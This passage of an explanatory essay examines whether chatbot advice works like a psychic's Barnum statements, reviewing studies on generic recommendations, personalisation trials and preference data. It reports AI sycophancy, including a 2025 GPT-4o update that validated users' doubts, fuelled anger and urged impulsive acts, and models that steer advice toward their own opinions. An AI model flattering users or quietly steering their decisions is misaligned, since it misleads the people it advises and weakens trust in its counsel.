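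There is still good evidence that models favour common answers. In *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) took pairs of Facebook pages that each of 1,000 users already followed and asked GPT-4o which one the user should follow next. They compared its choices with random picks from the same pairs. With no information about the user, GPT-4o chose more popular pages, which made its choices 0.21 standard deviations less distinctive than the random picks. With a profile of the user, the drop was only 0.08 standard deviations.

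In a second experiment, 348 people picked films, books and podcasts from lists of 150, and a newer model also picked for them. Leaving out personal information had a much larger effect than in the first experiment. When the model had no personal information, its choices were about 1.4 standard deviations less distinctive than the people's own, but when it had a summary of the person's ChatGPT history, they were about 0.5 standard deviations more distinctive.

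So missing information explains much of the genericness, as we would expect if vague prompts are the cause. But an unusual recommendation doesn't necessarily suit the person who gets it. People with unusual tastes were generally no more likely than others to get unusual picks from the informed model, unless it had seen their actual choices of films, books or podcasts.

Chatbots' advice also seems uniform in manner. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro 1,280 personal situations from Reddit. Another model sorted each reply by whether it comforted, challenged or gave neutral practical help, and whether it did so constructively. Between 91.3 and 99.8 percent of the models' replies were constructive comfort, compared with 46.2 percent of the replies that Reddit users had favoured. Using a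 different model as judge changed the size of the gap but not its direction.

Two reassuring replies can recommend different things, so this doesn't show that the advice itself was the same. More variety also doesn't always make replies better. When Kumar and colleagues trained a smaller model to imitate the human replies, its output became much more varied, but it was also more cynical and offered empty comfort more often. People with experience of giving advice ranked the imitations above the original model's replies only about a quarter of the time.

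A simple statistical classifier applied to the smaller model's internal activity just before it replied could identify 75 percent of the situations that called for a constructive challenge, but the model challenged constructively in only 5 percent of them. Much of the signal was already present in simple features of the prompt, and the classifier doesn't show that the model uses it. Still, the information needed for a less uniform reply was available, so a vague prompt can't be the whole explanation in this case.

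Different companies' models also give similar answers. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) describes a large test of models on open-ended prompts by Jiang and colleagues, who called the result an "Artificial Hivemind". Individual models repeated themselves, and the similarity between models was even stronger. A second chatbot may therefore give you less independent advice than a second friend would.

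Chatbots can still give different users different answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi and Aiersilan (2026) asked six models four questions about quitting smoking on behalf of twelve invented users. All six mentioned prescription medicines less often to teenagers than to adults, by 32 to 67 percentage points. That makes medical sense, because guidelines don't recommend those drugs for minors. Five also gave fewer facts to users who presented themselves as healthcare experts, which is harder to defend, although experts may need fewer.

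The way people write their prompts also matters. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) simulated the working lives of people who followed a model's advice. The simulated people ended up wealthier when the advice came from prompts written by people with greater financial literacy or more experience of AI. Every group had the same luck with jobs and investments, so the gap came from the prompts and the replies to them, and generic replies would not have produced it.

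### What users contribute

Bjarnason is right that enthusiasts are unreliable judges of chatbots, because someone who already thinks machines are close to human intelligence is likely to read a reply generously. But knowing who uses chatbots most doesn't tell us how much of a reply's meaning comes from the user. To find that out, researchers need to give the same reply to people with different beliefs about it. Snyder did this with horoscopes, and experimenters have since done it with AI.

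Bjarnason's essay also says that intelligence is no protection, and that clever people may be easier to fool because they invent better explanations for what they saw. That may be true of some people, but it makes the theory harder to test. If a sceptic's doubts count as seeing through the trick and an expert's praise counts as having fallen for it, no opinion about chatbots could count against the theory. A fair test has to use something other than opinions, such as whether the blade came out well.

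Users also cannot be supplying all the meaning, because models steer their advice toward their own opinions. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) put 220 contested questions to six models, such as whether an employee should report a colleague's mistake. All six could argue either side while showing almost no preference. When a user who leaned one way asked for advice on the same question, each model's advice shifted toward its own opinion, though by very different amounts. By contrast, a cold reader who wants a satisfied client follows her reactions, as Mulholland's reader did when he told the widow to remarry.

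Bjarnason's claim that the effect builds up over repeated conversations has more support. In a five-day experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, several changes in how people related to the chatbot came mainly from repeated exposure, whether or not the chatbot was personalised. This is consistent with the loop he describes, but people could also have been getting used to a tool.

### Training on ratings

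Bjarnason's most original claim, made briefly in a note on his website, is that training promotes answers that feel more accurate because people rate them higher. He is referring to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank several replies to the same prompt. The developers use the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which replies people will prefer. They then adjust the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

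According to the essay, many of the raters are low-paid workers who lack the time or knowledge to check facts. They judge answers by tone and structure, so the chatbot learns to sound right, and Barnum statements sound right to nearly everyone.

The closest test of this comes from researchers at Meta. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three public collections of human rankings and scored replies on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating what the user had said. For each collection, the table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more validating reply minus the share in which they preferred the less validating one, in percentage points.

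| Collection | Who compared the replies | All claims | Correct factual claims | Wrong moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for validation is weak, and in all three collections the most common result was a tie. Much of that preference also appears where the user was right. In Chatbot Arena, however, people strongly preferred replies that validated wrong moral or interpersonal claims. The paid crowdworkers showed much less of this bias than members of the public choosing the answer they liked, which counts against Bjarnason's claim that underpaid raters are to blame.

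Barnum statements describe the reader's character, so the most relevant claims are those users make about themselves. Only Community Alignment had enough unsupported claims of this kind to analyse, and its annotators leaned against the more validating reply by 7.7 points. This is only one result, but it is the opposite of what Bjarnason's account predicts.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on these rankings, so they couldn't show how much even a weak preference matters once training amplifies it. An accident at OpenAI gives some idea. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled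 their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Users who tried it before release seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it within days.

This is good evidence that rewarding approval can make a chatbot more agreeable, although OpenAI changed several things at once. But human ratings may not be the main source of chatbots' reassuring manner when they give advice. Kumar and colleagues tested Olmo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released versions from successive stages of training. Before any training as an assistant, 26.9 percent of its replies were constructive comfort. The share rose to 70.2 percent after training on example replies and 78.2 percent after training on preferred and rejected replies, then fell to 74.0 percent in the final version. Most of the rise came from imitating examples, before the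 model learned from preferences. But the examples may themselves reflect what people like, and comparing released versions can't isolate the effect of each method.

Automated ratings can also reward agreement with the user. Developers often have one model grade another's replies against written criteria. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write criteria for "social harmony", the criteria rewarded replies that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then chose 20 values likely to encourage agreement and trained versions of a small model on criteria that favoured or opposed each one. The versions trained to favour these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of tests, against 36.9 percent for the others, a modest gap given that the values were chosen to produce one.

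They measured the largest effect without any training, when they placed a short profile of the user directly before the question. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference.

A warmer tone doesn't always bring more agreement, however. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that most of the nine models it tested used more emotionally validating language when they had personal data. In one set of problems, eight of the nine were also less likely to accept the user's framing.

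The case against training has a larger gap, which is that these studies measured agreement, comfort and validation rather than Barnum statements. "You were right to shout at your sister on Sunday" is validating, but it applies to too few people to be a Barnum statement. A Barnum statement such as "You sometimes doubt your decisions" applies to nearly everyone and is hardly flattering. It is plausible that ratings reward Barnum statements too, since people rate them as accurate, but none of these studies tested this.

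### What the mathematical proofs refute

Bjarnason's conclusion combines the broad claim that chatbots have no intelligence and any appearance of it comes from the user with the narrower claim that the feeling of receiving personal insight can come from the user. He offers only two explanations for the appearance of intelligence: either the industry has accidentally created a new kind of mind, or the intelligence is an illusion. *A psychic's con* calls this a false choice, because developers may have deliberately and successfully imitated some of what minds do.

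Results in mathematics have since refuted the broad claim. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". Quanta Magazine reports that this resolved one of the $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers open since 1859. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes the proof as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step, with no human-readable paper.

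An illusion in the user's mind can't explain these results, because Lean accepts or rejects a proof regardless of what anyone feels about it, whereas a horoscope needs a reader who finds meaning in it. Alpöge guided Claude for months, so someone might give him most of the credit. That argument is weaker for the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, since most of them took only a single prompt. People can still disagree about whether to call this intelligence or understanding, but the models did much more than seem to reason.

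The narrow claim still holds. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis contains everything needed to settle it, but "I feel stuck at work" leaves out the visa. Even a model that can prove the hypothesis can't deduce a fact about a stranger that she hasn't mentioned and her words don't imply. A more capable model might make the problem worse by making generic advice sound more personal, but it could also be better at noticing that something is missing.

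### Three senses of "exploit"

People who say that chatbots exploit the Barnum effect could mean that someone intends chatbots to do so, that training pushes them to, or that they and their makers merely benefit from the effect. These accusations differ in seriousness and need different evidence.

Evidence that a company intended the effect would include instructions to staff, or criteria for raters, that favour vague statements because users will think the statements are about them. Evidence of intent in a model could include written reasoning to the same effect. Researchers could also tell the model that the user plans to compare the reply she gets with other people's, and see whether it stops presenting general statements as personal insights. None of the studies above found, or looked for, such evidence.

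Bjarnason thinks it extremely unlikely that the industry planned the effect, and compares developers to psychics who sincerely believe in their own powers. OpenAI certainly wanted users to like GPT-4o, and it released the flattering version partly because users liked it. But wanting approval doesn't mean wanting to deceive people about how personal an answer is. A company's account of its own motives is weak evidence, but OpenAI also withdrew a version that users liked.

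Training could push chatbots towards the Barnum effect without anyone intending it, but only if two things happen. First, raters would have to prefer a reply that presents a common truth as a personal insight over an equally warm and useful one that admits it is general. Second, training on those preferences would have to make such replies more frequent than they would otherwise be. Researchers could test this by collecting ratings for matched pairs of replies and training two copies of a model, one with the ratings and one without. There is partial evidence of both steps for replies that validate the user, but the claim that training also encourages Barnum statements is only a reasonable guess.

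The easiest claim to establish is that chatbots merely benefit from the Barnum effect. It requires that replies to vague prompts are often generic, and that users think better of the assistant because they mistake these replies for personal ones. There is good evidence for the first part. The older psychology research would lead us to expect the second, and Willison's experience fits it. When he called the personality readings junk, he got "quite a bit of pushback" from people on Twitter.

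The best-supported accusation is also the mildest, that chatbot companies benefit by accident when users mistake general advice for personal advice. A doctor whose patients feel better after any consultation similarly benefits from the placebo effect without doing anything wrong. But if a company learned that users were making this mistake and kept rewarding its model for the resulting ratings, it would be hard to call the benefit accidental.

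### Asking in the open

Chatbots also differ from psychics in that they can ask questions openly. A cold reader has to disguise his questions because his reputation depends on seeming to know things without being told. If he asked the widow outright whether her husband had died and whether another man had proposed, she would have no reason to be impressed when he repeated those facts to her.

An assistant doesn't have this problem, because nobody expects it to know a user's circumstances already. It can ask the woman who feels stuck whether anything would make it risky for her to resign, and its advice improves once she tells it about the visa. How often assistants ask, and whether their training discourages them from asking, are separate questions.

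A conversation with a chatbot also leaves a written record. Hyman's tea-leaf client forgot how much she had said, but chatbot users can scroll up and see which facts they supplied.

Memory features weaken this safeguard. If the woman mentions her visa in March and the assistant brings it up in October, she may have forgotten that she told it and be as impressed as a psychic's client. The remedy, which Willison used, is for the assistant to show her the note it relied on.

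## Whether people feel understood by advice not made for them

The results on personality sketches may not carry over to AI advice. Forer's students took a general sketch to be about them, but they believed that a psychologist had studied their answers to a questionnaire. Someone who types nine words into a chatbot knows how little she has told it. She also wants to know what to do, not what she is like.

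Recent experiments suggest that people will call a fixed text personal if it flatters them. They also suggest that people notice when a chatbot really has information about them, but that this makes little difference to whether they follow its advice.

### One prediction for everyone

Eunhae Lee came closest to repeating Forer's experiment with AI as the supposed source. For *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, a master's thesis at MIT, Lee recruited 300 people online and kept the 238 who finished and passed the attention checks. They gave the date, hour and place of their birth and took a short personality test. Then they played an investment game, dividing $10,000 of pretend money among high-, medium- and low-risk investments over ten rounds. Each player could consult a "customized" portfolio recommendation, which was the same for everyone.

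Lee told the participants that they would receive personalised predictions about their future investing, one from astrology, one from their personality type and one from an AI, but the predictions existed before anyone played. Half of the participants, chosen at random, read that they invested by reason rather than emotion and would earn above-average returns, while the other half read that they were impulsive and would earn below-average returns. The AI version began with a line about sifting through "the digital echo of your actions".

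Participants rated each prediction from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. The first two columns of figures are averages across all three supposed sources, and the last two are a statistical model's estimates for the AI prediction alone.

| How far the prediction seemed | All sources, favourable | All sources, unfavourable | AI only, favourable | AI only, unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 5.18 | 3.70 | 5.50 | 3.88 |
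| Valid | 4.89 | 3.70 | 5.20 | 3.83 |
| Useful | 4.34 | 3.61 | 4.53 | 3.72 |
| Reliable | 4.07 | 3.32 | 4.30 | 3.39 |

People who got favourable predictions agreed, on average, that the text was personal to them, even though it had been prepared before they arrived. This is an example of sham personalisation. But the cover story alone was not enough to make a prediction seem personal, because the unfavourable predictions came with the same story and scored slightly below neutral. Favourability also had about twice as large an effect on how personal the AI prediction seemed as on how useful it seemed. People may more readily believe that praise is about them than that it will help them.

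Lee told everyone that the predictions were personal, without a comparison group like the one in Snyder's 1974 horoscope experiment, so we can't tell how much the cover story contributed. No one received a prediction based on how they had actually played, so we also don't know whether participants would have rated a real one higher.

The predictions weren't quite Barnum statements either, because they didn't fit everyone. Many people invest on impulse, and roughly half of investors must do worse than the typical one, so the favourable text was probably false of many participants who accepted it. This makes the result better evidence about flattery than about Barnum statements. But most of these participants may have played the game calmly, in which case the favourable text was also more accurate than the unfavourable one.

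Participants rated the AI prediction 0.66 points more valid than the astrological one, although both made the same claims. This resembles Hyman's experiment in the 1950s, in which students were more impressed by a sketch said to come from a "Harvard" test than by the same sketch said to come from an astrologer. Participants rated the personality prediction about as valid as the AI one, so people seem to trust a prediction labeled as AI roughly as much as one based on a psychological test.

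Lee also found that people who believed the AI prediction tended to believe the other two, and takes this as a sign of "rational superstition", or trust in AI based on intuition rather than evidence. A simpler explanation is that the three predictions made the same claims about the reader, so anyone who recognised herself in one had good reason to accept the others.

Bjarnason had suggested that clever people might be easier to fool. Lee measured how analytically participants thought, using a short test with tempting wrong answers and a scale of how much they enjoyed thinking. The combined score had no significant effect on belief in the predictions.

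The researchers wrote the first predictions and used ChatGPT to produce variations on them. Participants only read and rated three paragraphs. They never talked to a chatbot, so they couldn't ask a question, object or add a fact about themselves.

### Fortunes from a real chatbot

Many people ask real chatbots for texts much like Lee's. In early 2025, a trend of telling fortunes with the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek spread across Xiaohongshu, a social network similar to Instagram. Li, Wang and colleagues studied the trend in *Divination by Prompt* (2026), collecting 232 posts and 23,340 comments and interviewing 26 users and six professional diviners. In a typical prompt, the user tells the chatbot to act as a master of *bazi*, a traditional system for reading a person's fate from their time of birth. The user then gives their birth time, sex, birthplace and current home.

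A language model sorted the comments by attitude, and its labels agreed moderately well with those of two human readers on a sample of 224. It classed 42.8 percent of the comments as expressing belief in the readings, 17.8 percent as expressing disbelief, and the rest as neutral or unclear. Of the comments that expressed either belief or disbelief, about 71 percent expressed belief.

That figure isn't the share of all users who find the readings accurate, because Li and colleagues searched for a single phrase combining "DeepSeek" with an internet term for mystical practices, which found people who were already interested. People who get an uncanny reading also have more reason to post about it than people who get a dull one. Most people who post on the site are women under about 30, who may not react as other users would. Professional fortune-tellers biased the sample somewhat in the opposite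 direction by joining the threads to call DeepSeek inaccurate and advertise their own services.

The comments are more useful as evidence of what people count as accurate. One student, who was studying financial management and handled new media for the student council, was impressed that DeepSeek had suggested careers in finance and recommended exploring social media. But a birth date, a sex and a city give a chatbot about as much information as a cold reader gets from looking at a client. A young person who asks about careers is quite likely to be a student, and both suggestions would suit many students.

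In another case, an interviewee's boyfriend was driving abroad and didn't know the local traffic rules well. He drew tarot cards and asked DeepSeek whether they meant he would get a ticket. Sometimes it answered that the police might have spotted him but were too lazy to write one. That answer fits any day without a ticket, whether or not any police were nearby. The interviewee called the readings "incredibly accurate".

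Some of the reported successes can't be Barnum statements. One commenter wrote that DeepSeek had identified a change of school in fourth grade, which would be false of most people. But a chatbot that makes many guesses about many users will sometimes get an unusual fact right, and the users who write about it are the ones it got right. Psychics use the same method, called "shotgunning", on an audience, and here the audience is a whole social network. Li and colleagues attribute the impression of accuracy largely to the Barnum effect and to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what supports a belief. Both explanations are plausible, but we can't tell from comments about readings how much each contributes, or how many readings failed.

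Many users tried to check the readings. Some entered the same birth details more than once and lost faith if the answers differed. "Three tries, three different answers", one complained. Others put the same question to several chatbots and trusted the answer if the chatbots agreed. The first check is sensible, since a reading that changes each time can't depend only on the birth details. The second is weaker than it looks, because different companies' models tend to give similar answers anyway.

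A reading can also comfort someone who doesn't believe it. One interviewee, who was preparing for a postgraduate entrance exam, said the readings made her less anxious but that she didn't think they were real. A researcher who asked her only whether the chatbot had helped might have concluded that she believed the readings.

### Noticing when an answer is personal

Users also complain that answers are too vague. In a thread about lottery predictions, one person was frustrated by DeepSeek's vague results, and another advised telling it exactly what was wanted and correcting it until it gave that. For most topics, between 10 and 25 percent of the comments that Li and colleagues collected asked for, shared or discussed prompts. These users evidently understood that the answer depended on the prompt. The fortune-tellers who advertised their services also called DeepSeek generic, but they were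 selling an alternative. These examples show that some users don't accept a general answer as personal, but not how common such complaints are.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested more directly whether people notice, in a five-day experiment. Participants talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The survey version had a summary of a long questionnaire about the participant's personality, values, hobbies and recent life events. The memory version had notes from the previous days' conversations, and the plain version had neither.

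After the last conversation, participants rated their agreement with four statements, including "The AI assistant seemed to know me well" and "The AI assistant's responses were generic". On a seven-point scale combining these ratings, the memory version scored 0.80 points higher for personalisation than the plain version, and the survey version scored 0.94 points higher. People noticed the personalisation even though the chatbots were instructed to use the facts subtly and not to reveal directly that they had them.

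This is good evidence that people can often tell when a chatbot knows something about them, but it doesn't show that they recognise generic advice. Akbulut and colleagues report the differences between the groups but not the groups' average scores, so the plain version may also have scored well above the middle of the scale. If it did, its users felt known by a chatbot that kept no memory of them from one day to the next. Users were also asked only once, after five days, when the memory version had four days of notes to draw on.

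Participants seem to have placed little value on what they noticed. They judged all three versions about equally competent. Their ratings of usefulness rose over the five days, but no faster with personalisation than without it. Because this compares only rates of increase, there could still be a small, steady difference in usefulness. Personalisation didn't make people feel closer to the chatbot either. Each day they chose the picture that best showed how close they and the AI were, and closeness increased at about the same rate in all three groups.

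The plain chatbot wasn't giving generic advice, so the result doesn't show that people are indifferent to whether advice is really about them. It was instructed to give "helpful and specific responses", and each participant spent at least a quarter of an hour telling it about a relationship. By then it probably had most of the information that mattered. If someone is planning a difficult conversation with her sister, her taste in films and her views on politics will rarely change what she should say. The extra facts made the chatbot seem better acquainted with the user, but few of them may have affected what the user should do. If so, participants were right to find the advice no more useful.

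### Acting on the advice

People may praise advice that they never use, so it helps to know what they do afterwards. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK government's AI Security Institute with 2,302 people broadly representative of the UK population. Most of them spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o, then one of the most popular models, about a problem with their health, career or relationships. Beforehand they answered questions about the area they had chosen. The career questions covered, for instance, whether their progress had stalled and whether they had picked the wrong career, so some participants were probably much like the woman who feels stuck at work. Two to three weeks later, 95 percent returned and reported whether they had followed the advice.

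The researchers randomly varied whether the chatbot's instructions stressed safe practice, whether they asked for concrete steps, and whether they included personal information such as the participant's age, questionnaire scores and answers about the problem. A control group talked to the chatbot about a hobby or interest.

Of the people who discussed a problem, 75.6 percent said they had followed the advice. The figure was 77.7 percent when the chatbot had their personal information and 73.6 percent when it didn't, a difference of about 4 percentage points, though the data are compatible with anything from 0.2 to 8. Neither asking for concrete steps nor stressing safety reliably changed how many people followed the advice. The chatbot made about as many suggestions with the personal information as without it, so the small gain didn't come from giving people more to choose from.

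Even without the personal information, the chatbot's instructions included the participant's topic and an answer to one question about it, and the chatbot and participant then talked for 20 minutes. The 73.6 percent is therefore not the rate at which people follow generic advice. The trial compared a chatbot that had information about the participant's problem with one that also had the personal information.

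The chatbot also gave suggestions to the hobby group, and 59.5 percent of that group later said they had followed its advice. Some of the advice was presumably easy to follow, and some people may have said yes because they thought the researchers hoped for it. Nobody checked what participants actually did. Discussing a real problem rather than a hobby raised the figure by 16 points, about four times the effect of the personal information.

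Luettgau and colleagues suggest that the personal information helped the chatbot make its advice more feasible and useful. But the advice may merely have felt more personal, and the trial can't separate these explanations.

### Surprise and flattery

Immediately after the conversation, participants rated how surprising, concrete, safe and valuable the advice was, and whether they intended to follow it. People who found it more surprising were more likely to report following it, even when the analysis controlled for the other ratings.

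This fits poorly with a pure Barnum account, in which people accept a statement because it matches what they already believe about themselves. Generic advice such as "Talk to your manager" would surprise hardly anyone who feels stuck at work. If people followed advice because it was familiar, surprising advice should have put them off. Instead, they seem to have given some weight to hearing something new.

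The researchers didn't vary how surprising the advice was, so surprise may not have made people act. Someone determined to change her life might ask more searching questions, get less obvious answers and be more willing to act on them. General statements can be surprising too. The subject who called a Barnum text "surprisingly accurate" was surprised by how well it seemed to fit, although its content was commonplace.

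Participants also rated how valuable the advice would be to other people, which is close to asking whether it was generic. These ratings had no clear relation to whether participants followed the advice, so people don't seem to reject advice because it would also help others. That is reasonable, since good advice about sleep or exercise helps nearly everyone. Participants' ratings of how valuable the advice was to themselves had no clear relation to following it either, perhaps because the analysis already accounted for their intention to follow it.

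Flattery fits the Barnum account better. Luettgau and colleagues used a language model to score the chatbot's messages for several kinds of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The overall score didn't predict whether people followed the advice, but people were more likely to follow it when the chatbot flattered them or sought their approval. The researchers examined the kinds separately only after seeing the main results, so this is weaker evidence than a planned test. It is consistent with Lee's experiment, in which people found a flattering prediction more personal and more valid.

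People who rated their problem as very severe were the least likely to act on the chatbot's advice, but 62 percent of them still did. The stakes of the advice, judged by how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming it was, made no clear difference to whether people followed it. A user who might resign on a chatbot's suggestion therefore can't count on being more careful just because the decision is important.

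### The first-day drop

In the DeepMind experiment, personalisation at first seemed to make people less willing to act on the chatbot's advice. After the first conversation, participants rated their willingness to do so from 1 to 7. The memory group scored 0.34 points lower than the plain group, and the survey group 0.39 lower. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find a chatbot presumptuous when it seems to know them before they are acquainted.

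This can't explain the memory group's result. On the first day the memory version had no memories, so it had no more information about its users than the plain version did. But its instructions were different. Both personalised versions received a page of guidance on personalisation, which included the line "very few of your responses should be generic and universally applicable". It also included an instruction to match the user's tone, which the plain version's instructions didn't mention. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the difference in instructions may explain the drop.

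A chatbot may do worse if it has to avoid generic advice but has no facts to make its advice specific. It might pad its answers with guesses, or leave out general advice that would have helped the user. This is speculation, but an experimenter could test it by giving the plain version the same guidance.

The survey group's willingness rose faster than the plain group's over the following days, and by the fifth conversation the gap had roughly halved. The memory group's willingness didn't rise significantly faster than the plain group's.

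The British trial is better evidence of what personal information does, because its researchers added the information to otherwise identical instructions and asked people what they had done rather than what they would do. Its small positive effect should therefore count for more than the first-day drop.

The DeepMind experiment also tested whether using a personalised chatbot makes people more credulous. At the end, participants listed as many uses for a paperclip as they could, after being told they would earn more for each physically possible use. An assistant offered 20 suggestions, half of them impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. People who had used the personalised chatbots accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others did. The memory group accepted, on average, about 0.5 more of the possible suggestions. The task had nothing to do with relationships, so it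 provides little evidence about personal advice, but there was no sign that five days with a personalised chatbot damaged people's judgment.

### Following advice and feeling better

If advice suits people, those who take it should tend to end up better off. The British trial combined ten questionnaires on mood, health, sleep, work and social life into one well-being score. Such scores usually have a standard deviation close to 1, so the differences the trial found were small.

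Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than people who had discussed a hobby, relative to their starting scores. Chatting about a hobby is pleasant, so this needn't mean the advice did harm. Two to three weeks later, the difference had shrunk to 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. At that follow-up, people whose chatbot had personal information about them scored slightly higher (by 0.05) than people whose chatbot didn't, but no higher than the hobby group.

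People who followed the advice agreed more strongly that it had made them feel better than people who didn't, by about one point on a five-point scale. The difference was the same in the group given advice about a hobby, so feeling helped doesn't show that the chatbot understood the person's problem. People who follow advice may also be more motivated to begin with, or more inclined to report good news.

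A single conversation may be too little to change anyone's well-being, and the benefits of some good advice take longer than three weeks to appear. The trial also had no group that discussed a problem but received either no advice or advice meant for someone else. An automatic filter screened the chatbot's messages for harm, but nobody assessed whether each recommendation suited the person who got it. The high rate at which people followed the advice therefore shows that chatbots influence people, but not whether the advice was worth following.

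### The comparison that is missing

The two chatbot trials show that people can often tell whether advice is tailored, but that their opinion of it and their willingness to follow it depend only weakly on the tailoring. Users clearly noticed personalisation, but it didn't change how competent they thought the chatbot was. Extra personal information raised the share who followed its advice by about 4 percentage points.

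People may have treated the two kinds of advice much alike because they care more about whether a chatbot listens and responds warmly than about whether its advice suits them. If so, the Barnum effect could easily occur. Or the personal facts may seldom have changed what the chatbot recommended, in which case people were right to treat the advice much alike. The trials don't show which explanation is correct, because neither measured how often the personal facts changed the recommendation or whether the changed version was better.

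Neither trial tested replies to vague prompts. Participants talked for at least 15 minutes before giving their opinions, whereas someone who types that she feels stuck at work may read one answer and stop there.

None of these studies varied both the advice and what people believed about it. Snyder changed what people believed about a single horoscope. The two chatbot trials changed what the chatbot knew, but didn't tell participants which version they had used until the end. An experiment that varied both would give some people advice written for them and others advice written for someone else, and tell half of each group that it was personal and half that it was general. If the label mattered more than the advice, the Barnum effect would explain much of chatbots' appeal. The effect would matter much less if people preferred the advice written for them whatever the label said. The experiment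 would also need to measure whether the advice suited people, which is harder than collecting ratings.

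## When the assistant lacks the facts: unsuitable advice and invented details

An assistant that doesn't know about the visa can go wrong in two opposite ways. It can give advice that suits most people who feel stuck at work, such as taking a few months off to look around, but this woman would lose her right to stay in the country if she followed it. Or it can guess, and tell her that her savings put her in a strong position when she has never mentioned any. This second failure is false specificity, where the answer seems to suit her in particular but the assistant made up the details.

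### Advice that is safe for most people

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) studied unsuitable advice in *Safe for Whom?* by scoring the same answers twice. They collected 2,700 Reddit posts about health and money and had a language model turn them into everyday questions, such as how to tell whether a house is too expensive. The questions left out the circumstances of the person asking. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered them.

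Professionals in healthcare and finance then wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. Each profile covered 14 facts, including age, income, debt, family situation and health. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as a low income, a chronic illness and few friends. The models giving the advice never saw the profiles. OpenAI's o3 model rated the safety of each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once without a profile and once with each client's profile.

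| Model and topic | Unknown user | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, money | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, money | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, money | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| GPT-5, health | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, health | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, health | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

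On this scale, 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". The same answers scored about 5 for an unknown user and about 3 for a highly vulnerable one. For users with few problems, the scores rose slightly.

One of the imaginary clients is a 17-year-old girl who has recently regained a healthy weight after anorexia and is still in therapy. She asks how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The assistant recommends smaller portions, regular weighing and a waist measurement every two weeks. This is cheap and sensible advice for most people who ask, but it could cause this girl to relapse. The assistant tells anyone with a history of disordered eating to consult a professional, but only after all the instructions.

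A second example is less convincing. A single father earns $18,000 a year from odd jobs, has no savings and owes $3,500 on credit cards. He asks what to do with a small inheritance. The reply tells him to put it in a savings account while he thinks, and then to pay off any expensive debt. Kempermann and colleagues call the savings account financially damaging, because the cards charge over 20 percent interest and the account would pay about 4. But that difference comes to roughly $47 a month, and the reply tells him to clear the debt next. They also worry that terms such as "CD ladders" would confuse him, which is fair. Still, the judge gave both replies a 2 or a 3, although delaying a card payment for a few weeks is much less dangerous than putting a girl with anorexia on a diet.

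The judge's instructions also account for some of the drop. They allowed it to subtract a point for highly vulnerable users and add one for users with strong resources. They also listed "generic advice ignoring user's specific constraints" as an example of moderate risk, so an answer could lose points for being generic. The professionals had to describe how unsafe advice might hurt each client, which probably made the clients easier to hurt than real people with the same income or illness. No human experts checked the scores. The pattern is the same for all three models and both topics, but a single judge produced all the scores, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The case of the girl with anorexia shows that the problem is real, but the averages don't reliably show how large it is.

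Ng, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *COACH meets QUORUM*, describe a milder case involving a real person. They used GPT-4o to advise people living with cancer or its after-effects, based on entries in a diary app. One user received the standard advice for someone who is struggling, which is to seek help from friends and family. But this user found social activities tiring and thought they burdened other people.

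### Saying more about yourself

The obvious remedy is for users to say more about themselves. Kempermann and colleagues tested this by adding one, three or five facts from a client's profile to each question. For both health and money, ten professionals ranked the 14 facts by their relevance to safe advice, and 100 regular chatbot users ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one. On average, the two groups' top fives shared 4.5 facts for health and 3.75 for money. So users seem to know fairly well which facts matter, at least when they see a list.

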